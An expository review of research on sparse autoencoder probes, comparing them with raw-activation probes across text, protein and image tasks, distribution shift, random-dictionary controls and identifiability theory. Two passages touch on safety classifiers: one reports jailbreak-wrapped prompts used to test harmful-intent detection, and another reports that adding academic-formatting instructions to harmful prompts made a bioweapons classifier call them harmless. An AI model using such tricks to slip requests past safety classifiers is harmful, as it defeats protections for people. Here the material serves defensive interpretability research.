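It changed average accuracy over four text classification tasks by less than one point in each of eight models, with 20 latents per probe. A likely reason is that the probe selects latents by how much information they carry about the label, and the dominant direction carries very little. A probe given only that direction was about 39 percent accurate, compared with 79 to 86 percent for the full embedding. Removing that direction from the raw embedding changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

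So massive activations are a serious problem for anyone who ranks latents by importance, but they don't explain why SAE probes fall behind. The same study provides another comparison with raw activations, and both sides used the average over the same tokens. These are the average accuracies, in percent, for five of the models with ordinary SAEs:

| Model | Raw embedding | 100 latents | 20 latents |
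| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 75.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9 | 82.6 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 83.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2 | 82.0 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4 | 83.9 | 79.8 |

The raw embedding was more accurate than 100 latents in all eight models, by 1.0 to 4.2 points. Unequal pooling can't explain the gap, but a larger dictionary or a bigger selection of latents might close some of it. These SAEs were small, with four latents per embedding dimension, and were trained on only five million tokens. Accuracy was still rising with the number of latents.

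### The choice of layer and dictionary

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main tests only on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where raw probes did best. This choice could have put SAE probes at a disadvantage, but that is less likely given what Gallifant and colleagues found. They tested layers 9, 20 and 31 of the same model, and SAE features typically scored highest at layer 20.

A better objection is that Gemma Scope's SAEs are general-purpose, so they may have no latent for a specialised concept, or only a poor one. When Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on extra biology text, its probes improved on every test set except the "human" one. Tillman and Mossing, by contrast, got good results without training their SAE on task-specific data, though that SAE was very large.

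Proteins offer a more extreme test because each problem has its own SAE and very few labels. A protein language model is trained on sequences of amino acids instead of words. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) adapted one such model, ESM2, to the relatives of five proteins and trained an SAE for each of six laboratory datasets. They then predicted how well mutated versions of a protein work, for example how brightly they glow. This task is regression rather than classification, but it still compares SAE features with raw activations. They averaged both over the sequence and fitted a linear model with an L2 penalty to each.

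Tsui and colleagues report that the SAE features did better in 58 percent of all their tests. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the variants matches the measured order and 0 when the two are unrelated. Averaging their results for randomly chosen test variants over the six datasets gives:

| Labelled variants | SAE features | Raw embedding | Difference | Difference without the fluorescent protein |
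| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The gain nearly disappears by 384 labels, which fits the prediction that SAE features mainly help when labels are scarce. But the gain is small, and much of it comes from one dataset, for green fluorescent protein. On that dataset, with 24 labels, the SAE features reached 0.38 and the raw embedding 0.26, but a probe on ESM2's output scores, which needs no SAE, reached 0.43. The results also varied a lot between repeated runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.14 for the SAE features at 24 labels.

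It is also unclear whether meaningful features caused the gain. With an L2 penalty, rotating the latents would change nothing, so the model didn't benefit from picking out a few relevant ones. The scale of the latents or the encoder's nonlinearity could explain the gain. Tsui and colleagues also didn't compare their specialised dictionaries with a general one. The advantage was largest for the fluorescent protein, which had by far the fewest unlabelled related sequences to learn from, only 396.

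### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think they come from testing SAEs on the wrong task. In a probing task, someone has already chosen a concept and labelled examples of it. A raw probe can use those labels to find the best direction for that concept, while an SAE's directions are learned without them. Peng and colleagues also cite a test with 500 concepts in which four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected concepts better than an SAE did. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority.

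They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, such as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline or what separates the speeches of two political parties. An ordinary probe can predict the clicks, but it doesn't list possible reasons for them. An SAE provides thousands of candidates, a language model can describe each one in words, and the researcher can check which ones predict the outcome. The concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, that the researcher hadn't guessed would attract clicks.

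In a good example of this use, Bricken and colleagues found that one of the latents their bioweapons classifier relied on was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. The latent counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the raw classifier labeled almost all of them harmless. They also searched for weaknesses using the individual numbers in the raw embedding, which led them to phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", but adding these had far less effect.

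The raw side of that comparison was weak because individual embedding dimensions are rarely interpretable. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a better approach on the task of distinguishing human-written text from ChatGPT's. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 was active mainly on punctuation, which led them to a flaw in the data: the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran the complete raw probe over millions of tokens of ordinary text and found that the tokens with the highest output were also mostly punctuation.

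The raw probe was enough in that case because it had mainly learned the flaw. A raw probe is a single direction, so a flaw that contributes only a little to its output would be harder to see. An SAE probe splits the decision into latents that a person can inspect one at a time. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage in principle, and also the practical advantage that public tools for describing latents already exist.

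Finding a flaw doesn't always produce a better classifier. Bricken and colleagues removed the academic formatting latent and retrained their SAE probe. Its performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets, which probably contained the same flaw, and stayed about the same on the "human" prompts.

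## Do discovered concepts hold up when the data change?

Discovered concepts have usually held up no better than raw activations when the data change, and in several tests they did worse. Many researchers had instead expected concepts to be most useful under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is later used on.

*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes three things a classifier can learn: noise, which fails on any new input; spurious correlations, which work on new inputs from the same source but fail elsewhere; and the true signal, which works everywhere. Suppose the harmless prompts in a training set include questions and the harmful ones are all instructions. A linear probe on thousands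 of raw activation values can rely partly on question marks, along with many weaker coincidences. A classifier limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to rely on such coincidences.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Smith and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect whether a user wants to cause harm, including when the request is wrapped in a jailbreak. They also wrapped some harmful-looking texts in innocent requests, such as counting the words. The shifted test set used other sources and other wrappers:

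| | Training | Shifted test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, an internal chat set |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a machine-generated suffix | Two others |
| Innocent wrappers | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
| Prompts | 4,046 | 3,850 |

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and over 0.999 on the shifted set. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts but clearly worse on the shifted ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

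They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each embedding, which uses all the active latents. This probe scored 0.0018 below the raw probe on the ordinary test set and 0.048 below it on the shifted one, so the dictionary had lost information that barely mattered until the prompts changed. Images show a similar gap between the information in an embedding and what can be recovered from its latents. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on the original representation had an F1 score of 0.998 on ten easy image classes, while the best combination of latents reached 0.897, though the two did not have equal supervision.

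Smith and colleagues had expected sparse probes to prefer the true signal, and they suggest several reasons why the probes might not. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. A spurious correlation may also have a latent as clean as the true signal's, which is a problem even with a perfect dictionary. If "question mark" and "violence" each have their own latent and both predict the training labels, sparsity does not favor "violence".

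The test favoured the raw probe in two ways. The raw probe scored so high that no method could beat it, so the experiment could only show SAE probes matching it or doing worse. The team had also used SAE latents to clean the data. A latent that detects question marks was among the best at separating the two sources, because only Alpaca contained questions. Without that discovery, the raw probe might have learned to rely on question marks and generalised less well.

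The team said that this result alone would not have led it to give SAE research a lower priority, but that other groups had found similar failures in probing, unlearning and steering. That evidence included the finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that the raw probe usually did better on their eight shifted datasets. The team kept using SAEs to explore data and debug, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

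### Answerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 passages and questions from the SQuAD dataset to look for single latents that detected this concept in SAEs with 131,000 latents. They then tested the latents on other kinds of question. One set asked for the value of an expression when one of its variables was undefined, and another asked for the age of a famous actor or an invented person.

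On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80 percent accurate and the raw probe about 90 percent. On other datasets, the results were erratic for both. A few latents matched the raw probe on IDK, a SQuAD-style dataset, and did well on the celebrity questions, where the raw probe did badly. The latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Retraining the raw probe on different samples of SQuAD also greatly changed its accuracy on the other datasets.

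For every dataset, the SAE had at least one latent that was more than 80 percent accurate, but it was often not one of those selected using SQuAD. The 2,000 labels from one source were not enough to identify the latents that transfer. Using up to five latents together improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

The main results use each latent's value before the activation function, which is a linear function of the embedding. Each "SAE feature" is therefore a linear probe whose direction is chosen from a list of 131,000 instead of fitted to the labels. Choosing a direction this way did not reliably protect against a shift in the data. The celebrity result is also weak evidence for SAEs, because it compares the best of several latents with one raw probe.

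### Personal data in real messages

The most favourable result for SAE probes comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The paper describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. To protect users' privacy, the researchers trained the classifiers only on synthetic messages. They tested them on real messages, which differed in format, length and the proportion of each kind of data.

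The classifiers labelled every token, using activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Missing personal data is the most serious error here, so the main measure was recall, the share of personal data items that a classifier finds. SAE probes had higher recall than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, and lost less recall when they moved from synthetic to real messages. Goodfire published the recall figures only as charts. Its headline figures of 96 and 51 percent compare the SAE probe with prompting the same language model, not with probes on raw activations. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

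It is hard to tell how much of the lead came from the SAE, because the SAE probe was a random forest and the main raw probe was a set of boosted decision trees. Both methods split on one input at a time, which suits SAE latents better than raw activations, whose individual values rarely match a concept. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept the best classifier for each type of input, but did not say which data it used to choose. The attention probes on raw activations do not split on one input at a time, and they came closer to the SAE probe. But an attention probe on the SAE latents also did worse than the random forest, so the choice of classifier must explain some of the difference.

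The SAE probes' advantage also had limits. A small language model fine-tuned on the task matched them when items had to be marked exactly, and beat them when marking half the item was enough. On English-only synthetic data, SAE probes did not beat raw probes.

Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because the shift was larger, the task involved single tokens, the dictionary was smaller, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. The last reason is plausible because the SAE was trained partly on Japanese web pages. The SAE may have learned directions from this unlabelled data that could not be learned from the synthetic labels.

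### Deleting a known shortcut

Discovered concepts can also help when someone already knows which correlation is spurious. The usual image test is Waterbirds, in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, a classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird type and background.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings into 50 concepts, used text descriptions to identify the background concepts, and rebuilt the embeddings without them. This raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6 percent. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), deleting background latents from SAEs gained 5 percent, while the paper's own method, which follows concepts from layer to layer, gained 23 percent.

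These gains need to be compared with a simple control. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rescaled raw embeddings so that they varied equally in every direction, without using concepts or information about backgrounds. This raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe on Waterbirds by 13.5 points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a text dataset. The set-ups differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a 5 percent gain is not enough to conclude that an SAE method beats rescaling.

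The strongest result on text comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear classifier on activations from a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test data had equal numbers of all four combinations of profession and gender. They found 67 SAE latents that influenced the classifier, read examples for each, and deleted the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession.

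| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Worst group (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Probe on similarity to chosen concept vectors | 83.3 | 67.7 |
| 55 latents deleted | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| 55 latents deleted, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| 55 single neurons removed, chosen using test labels | 75.5 | 41.5 |
| Trained on all four combinations | 93.0 | 91.9 |

With retraining, the edited classifier nearly matched one that had seen all four combinations of gender and profession. The training labels could not have produced this improvement, because they fit "man or woman" exactly as well as "professor or nurse". People supplied the missing information by interpreting the latents and judging which ones related to gender. A fair baseline on raw activations would use the same knowledge, for example by learning a gender direction from other labelled text and removing it, but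 the table doesn't include one.

Karvonen and colleagues built an automatic version of this test into SAEBench. It deletes 10 or 20 latents linked to the unwanted concept and computes

(accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on the right concept − original accuracy)

For the hand-made deletion above, the score before retraining is 26.6/31.1, or 0.86. The score ranks SAEs against each other and does not compare them with raw methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reuses the professor and nurse task with a search for influential latents that takes less compute, and reports comparable accuracy.

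### Combinations absent from training

If concepts combine properly, a classifier should handle a combination it has never seen without anyone editing it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. In their smallest example, training inputs contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and concepts 1 and 3 appear together only in the test data. The classifier must predict whether concept 1's strength is above 0.5.

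The three concept vectors in the earlier superposition example point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A linear probe on this example learns to compute the strength of concept 1 minus the strength of concept 3, which is the only linear rule that fits all possible training inputs. The subtraction does no harm in training because concept 3 never appears with concept 1.

| Strengths of concepts 1, 2 and 3 | Combination in training? | Probe's output | Above 0.5? | Correct answer |
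| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.4, 0) | yes | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| (0, 0.5, 0.8) | yes | −0.8 | no | no |
| (0.9, 0, 0.2) | no | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| (0.9, 0, 0.6) | no | 0.3 | no | yes |

If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this probe is perfect on the training combinations but only 62.5 percent accurate on the new one, where it misses three quarters of the positive cases. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a general formula for a version in which concept 1's vector is twice as long. At the same angles, their formula gives an accuracy of 75 percent.

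The larger experiments follow the same plan with up to 10,000 concepts. When concept 1 is present, the other concepts that appear with it come only from the first half of the list in training and only from the second half in the test.

### Searching for a code instead of computing it in one pass

An SAE's one-pass encoder has weights fitted to the combinations in its training data. The alternative mentioned earlier is to search for a sparse code h for each embedding y, using only the dictionary W:

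minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

FISTA is a standard algorithm for this problem. It starts with every entry of h at zero. Each step adjusts the entries to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them towards zero by a fixed amount, which sets the small ones to zero. It also carries over some momentum from the previous step to converge faster. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran 100 to 200 steps per input.

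In the three-concept example, suppose concept 1 has strength 0.6 and concept 2 has strength 1. Taking the dot product of the embedding with each concept vector gives only 0.1 and 0.7, because the two vectors partly cancel. These strengths do not rebuild the embedding, so a search would keep adjusting them. With a small λ and no negative strengths allowed, it would end up close to 0.6 and 1, whether or not that combination appeared in training.

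FISTA needs a dictionary, and on real data nobody knows the true one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore also tested *learned sparse coding*, which alternates between finding codes with the current dictionary and improving the dictionary to fit those codes.

With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97 percent accurate on the new combinations at every size. Learned sparse coding reached about 92 percent with up to 500 concepts, while the linear probe reached 83 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the raw embedding at any size.

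With thousands of concepts, learned sparse coding fell behind the linear probe because its dictionary was wrong. Its dictionary vectors had cosines above 0.9 with the true ones at 100 concepts, but only about 0.2 to 0.35 at 5,000, where SAEs were in the same range. TopK SAEs, unlike other SAEs, also reached 0.93 at 100 concepts, but the paper contradicts itself on whether they kept this advantage at larger sizes. Replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary did not consistently raise accuracy.

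More training data helped learned sparse coding far more than it helped SAEs. With 100 concepts, learned sparse coding recovered the concepts almost perfectly from 1,000 examples, while the SAEs improved little or got worse even with 100,000. A more powerful SAE encoder did not help in the three-concept example either. It recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but assigned every input with the new combination to one of the old ones.

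These experiments show that good concepts can outperform a linear probe on new combinations, at least in data built to match the theory. In these data, the embeddings are exact sums of random concept vectors, and only a few concepts are active at once. The experiments also don't test a small neural network on the raw embeddings. It might fail on the new combination too, but without that test, we can't tell how much of the gain requires a dictionary and how much any nonlinear classifier could provide.

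### The same methods on real text

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the methods on eight text classification datasets from SAEBench. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Learned sparse coding | Raw linear probe | SAE probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79 | 95.62 | 94.63 |
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |

Learned sparse coding scores highest on both models, but by only 0.17 points. If each dataset has 1,000 test texts, that is about 14 texts out of 8,000. If exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 3% of texts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.19 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The SAE probe's deficit of a full point on Gemma is much harder to explain by chance.

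None of the eight datasets holds out a combination of concepts from training, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the advantage seen on synthetic data. No text benchmark published in 2026 appears to fill this gap. The professor and nurse biographies come close, but their training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so the labels could stand for either gender or profession. Adding female professors from the same data would make profession the only one that fits the labels, and male nurses would then test whether a classifier can handle a new combination.

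### Withheld combinations in images

Image researchers do have such a benchmark. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) generated scenes in three artificial worlds and kept some combinations of properties, such as shape, size and material, for testing only. Models must answer questions about each scene. From the easy to the medium to the hard version, training covers fewer of the other combinations.

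They compared raw features from the image network DINOv2 with *slots*, a few vectors that each ideally describe one object. A separate model learns the slots without labels by reconstructing the raw features. Slots separate objects, while a concept dictionary separates properties such as red and cube, so this is a related test of discovery and not the same one. The table shows the change in accuracy from using slots or k-means clusters instead of raw features, in percentage points and averaged over the three worlds:

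| Question-answering network | Replacement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers | Slots | +2.6 | +5.0 | +2.8 |
| 2 layers | 7 clusters | −10.8 | −6.3 | −2.3 |
| 5 layers | Slots | −2.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 5 layers | 7 clusters | −19.5 | −13.5 | −6.2 |

Slots helped the small network, mostly in one of the three worlds, but barely helped the larger network. They also helped more with fewer training images, as the theory predicts. The clusters did much worse, so compressing the features without labels is not enough.

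Raw embeddings also support some generalisation to new combinations without a discovery step. In earlier work, Uselis and colleagues found this with linear probes trained on just 10 percent of all combinations.

Kapl and colleagues also gave the question-answering network the true properties of every object, the best output concept discovery could produce. On new combinations in one world, this network was almost 100 percent accurate after training on the easy version but at most about 80 percent accurate after training on the hard one, so perfectly separated inputs were again not enough to ensure high accuracy on new combinations.

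## Does a good score show that real concepts were found?

A good score is weak evidence that a method has found the concepts a network uses, because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with random parts score almost as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with their concept vectors fixed at random values. Classifiers that used a single latent per task averaged 0.69 accuracy on these SAEs and 0.72 on ordinary ones.

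The true concepts in a real network are unknown, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them directly. The closest substitute is artificial data, where researchers choose the concepts themselves.

### A test with 3,200 known concepts

Korznikov and colleagues generated embeddings of 100 numbers from 3,200 random concept vectors, with about 20 concepts active in each embedding. They gave every SAE the correct numbers of total and active latents, so a wrong choice of either could not explain a failure. All the concepts were equally common in the easier version, but in the harder version, which is closer to real data, the most common concepts could appear 20,000 times as often as the rarest.

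They tested the TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit on active latents across a whole batch, so some inputs get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a cut-off for each latent.

In the easier version, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the concepts and the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK still explained about 67 percent of the variance in the embeddings, even though only 3 of the 3,200 true concept vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned vector. In the harder version, TopK recovered 43 percent of the concepts and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, but all four explained about 71 percent of the variance.

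A completely random dictionary could also explain about 67 percent of the variance here. Out of 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions, the 20 that best match a given embedding have an average cosine of about 0.28 with it. Each accounts for only about 8 percent of the embedding's squared length, but a rough calculation suggests that all 20 together, with the best possible weights, account for about 69 percent.

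In the harder version, the most common 8 percent of concepts account for about 55 percent of all concept activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nine concepts in ten. The most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent of the activity. Since the SAEs mainly recovered common concepts, TopK's dictionary was more complete in practice than its 43 percent recovery rate implies. The gaps would have little effect on a classifier for a common concept, but a classifier for a rare one might have no useful features to draw on.

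Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where TopK SAEs with random parts again came close to fully trained ones.

### Three controls with random parts

For the tests on real activations, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

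- **Frozen decoder.** The concept vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Near-random decoder.** The concept vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent responds to a fixed random direction. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the concept vectors.

These are the results for BatchTopK on the SAEBench probing tasks, where guessing gives 0.50:

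| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy with 1 latent | Accuracy with 5 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Near-random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 in the headline comparison, but this setup is only partly random. The probe uses the latents rather than the concept vectors, and the encoder that computes those latents was trained. The random vectors also follow the covariance of real activations, so they point more often in directions along which the embeddings vary a lot. With uniformly random vectors, the accuracy was 0.669.

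The frozen encoder is the stricter control for classification because each of its latents responds to a random direction. With one latent, it still closes 62 percent of the gap between guessing and the trained SAE's score.

Readable latents are not much better evidence of real concepts, because automatic descriptions predicted the latents' activity almost as accurately for the near-random decoder (88 percent) as for the trained SAE (90 percent).

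### The best of many weak matches

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary alone can inflate probing scores, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match any given concept by chance.

Suppose a good linear probe separates two classes by 6 standard deviations, which makes it 99.9 percent accurate. If the embeddings vary equally in every direction within each class, a latent that responds to another direction separates the classes by 6 times the cosine between that direction and the probe's. In 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's embeddings, that cosine is typically about 0.02 for a random direction. The latent then separates the classes by about 0.1 standard deviations and is right 52 percent of the time. The best of many random directions does much better:

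| Random directions to choose from | Accuracy of the best, 2,304 dimensions | Accuracy of the best, 500 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 73,728 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The last column is relevant because real embeddings vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The frozen encoder's 0.638 is between the values in the two columns.

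Testing on new data can't expose these matches. A latent of pure noise that looks good on the training examples will fail on new ones, but a latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.09 to the right one carries a little information about the label in both. Combining several such directions recovers more of the right one, which is also why random concepts did so well in some image bottlenecks.

### How much the controls prove

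The near-random decoder can learn a lot, because a unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any concept. A detector doesn't need to match a concept exactly, so it matters little that, as Korznikov and colleagues calculate, the chance of any vector being able to reach a given concept exactly is below one in 10³¹⁵. In Chanin's synthetic tests, dictionaries with an average cosine of only 0.56 to the true vectors still detected single concepts almost perfectly when the probe used 16 latents.

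Tightening the limit is more informative. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a vector can move only about 0.31 towards a new concept, and one-latent accuracy fell slightly, from 0.659 to 0.637, which is about the same as the frozen encoder's score.

Full training does have an advantage, though. With five latents, the best control scored 3.0 to 7.9 percent below the fully trained SAE, depending on the model, layer and design. Picking the best of five controls each time also makes the controls look better than they are. The gap with one latent was larger at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, where full training scored 0.806 against 0.758 with BatchTopK and 0.813 against 0.736 with JumpReLU. In 21 of the 30 comparisons with three seeds each, full training was significantly better at one-latent probing.

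The concept vectors matter more in a test that edits the network's activations. The test swaps latents to change one fact about a city, for example, without changing others. At the middle layer, the frozen decoder scored 0.55 and the trained SAE 0.72, but the near-random decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.73. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs, and these scores support that reading.

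### When only one dictionary fits

Even if a dictionary scored perfectly on every test, a different dictionary might do equally well. Squires and Ravikumar approach this problem through *identifiability*. Concepts are identifiable if any two models that produce the same distribution of embeddings must have the same concepts, apart from harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling them.

Their main theorem compares two sets of ways to rewrite the concepts as new ones without losing information. The first set contains the rewritings that respect the assumptions about the concepts, such as sparsity. The second contains those that an allowed change to the dictionary can compensate for, so that the embeddings stay the same. The concepts are unique if only harmless rewritings belong to both sets.

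For example, suppose the concepts are independent, have equal variance and combine linearly, with no more concepts than dimensions. If they are all normally distributed, any rotation belongs to both sets. This is the ambiguity described earlier for disentangled codes. If at most one is normally distributed, any rotation that mixes concepts makes them dependent, so the only changes left are renaming the concepts and flipping their signs.

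For sparse dictionaries, the condition concerns the *spark*, the smallest number of concept vectors that are linearly dependent. If at most s concepts are active at once and the spark is greater than 2s, the dictionary is unique up to renaming and rescaling. This is partly because two different codes can't give the same embedding. If they did, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s concept vectors that equals zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2s.

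The earlier example with three concept vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees has a spark of 3, so it fails the condition when two concepts can be active. Someone who knows the three vectors can still work out the strengths if the strengths can't be negative. But if the strengths have no upper limit, the embeddings fill the whole plane, and vectors at 10, 130 and 250 degrees would fit just as well.

The artificial data with 3,200 concepts meet the condition comfortably. Any 100 random vectors in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark is 101, which is enough for up to 50 active concepts. Three of the four SAE designs still failed on these data. So even when the data determine a unique dictionary, training may not find it.

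Ordinary SAEs don't enforce the spark condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training, but computing the spark exactly is intractable for large dictionaries, so one would instead use a lower bound based on the largest cosine between any two concept vectors. That bound is too weak for an SAE like the ones above. With 73,728 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.02, so the bound can guarantee uniqueness for at most 24 active latents, whereas Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison used 160. The theorem also assumes that the model fits the embeddings exactly, and Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when it doesn't.

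Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more encouraging result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that true concepts exist, that the embeddings are sparse sums of the concepts' vectors, and that the concepts occur in a rich enough set of combinations. Under these assumptions, a smaller dictionary that still fits exactly must use at least twice as many concepts for some inputs. They also prove that an SAE with too few latents can still recover the most common concepts if the sparsity is right and its training loss is close to the minimum.

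They give the example of someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word shortens descriptions until a tree appears alone. Describing that tree would then take another word meaning "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better from the start. But if the tree and the sidewalk always appeared together, no method could separate them.

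### Training the same autoencoder again

A dictionary that reflects the network should reappear when someone repeats the training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

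By this standard, two SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their 32,768 latents. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1. The closest latent in the other run responded instead to punctuation and short connecting words.

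Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs, while longer training and the older L1 penalty increased the overlap. The greater overlap with L1 doesn't show that the concepts are more accurate, because every run could make the same mistake. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the penalty favours one latent for "red cube" over separate latents for "red" and "cube".

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to study the latents that change between runs. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Removing the unstable latents did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's next-word predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

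The unstable latents weren't pure noise either. Together they covered much the same subspace in every run, but each run divided it up differently. Rotating the features doesn't affect the performance of a classifier with an L2 penalty, so its accuracy could be about the same in every run even though the individual concepts changed.

More data helps with scores sooner than it helps with concepts. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. One-latent probing accuracy was often close to the reference even with 5 million. For ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents, it was 0.017 lower at one sparsity setting and 0.049 lower at another. The share of latents that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule was much more sensitive:

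| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference | ReLU latents shared with the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These percentages may even be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, which would make their dictionaries more alike.

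They also prove that SAEs trained on less data eventually learn the same dictionary as SAEs trained on all of it, but only if the dictionary is identifiable and training reaches the best solution. Adding data doesn't make either condition true. In GPT-2, about 8 percent of latents were still unstable after Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens.

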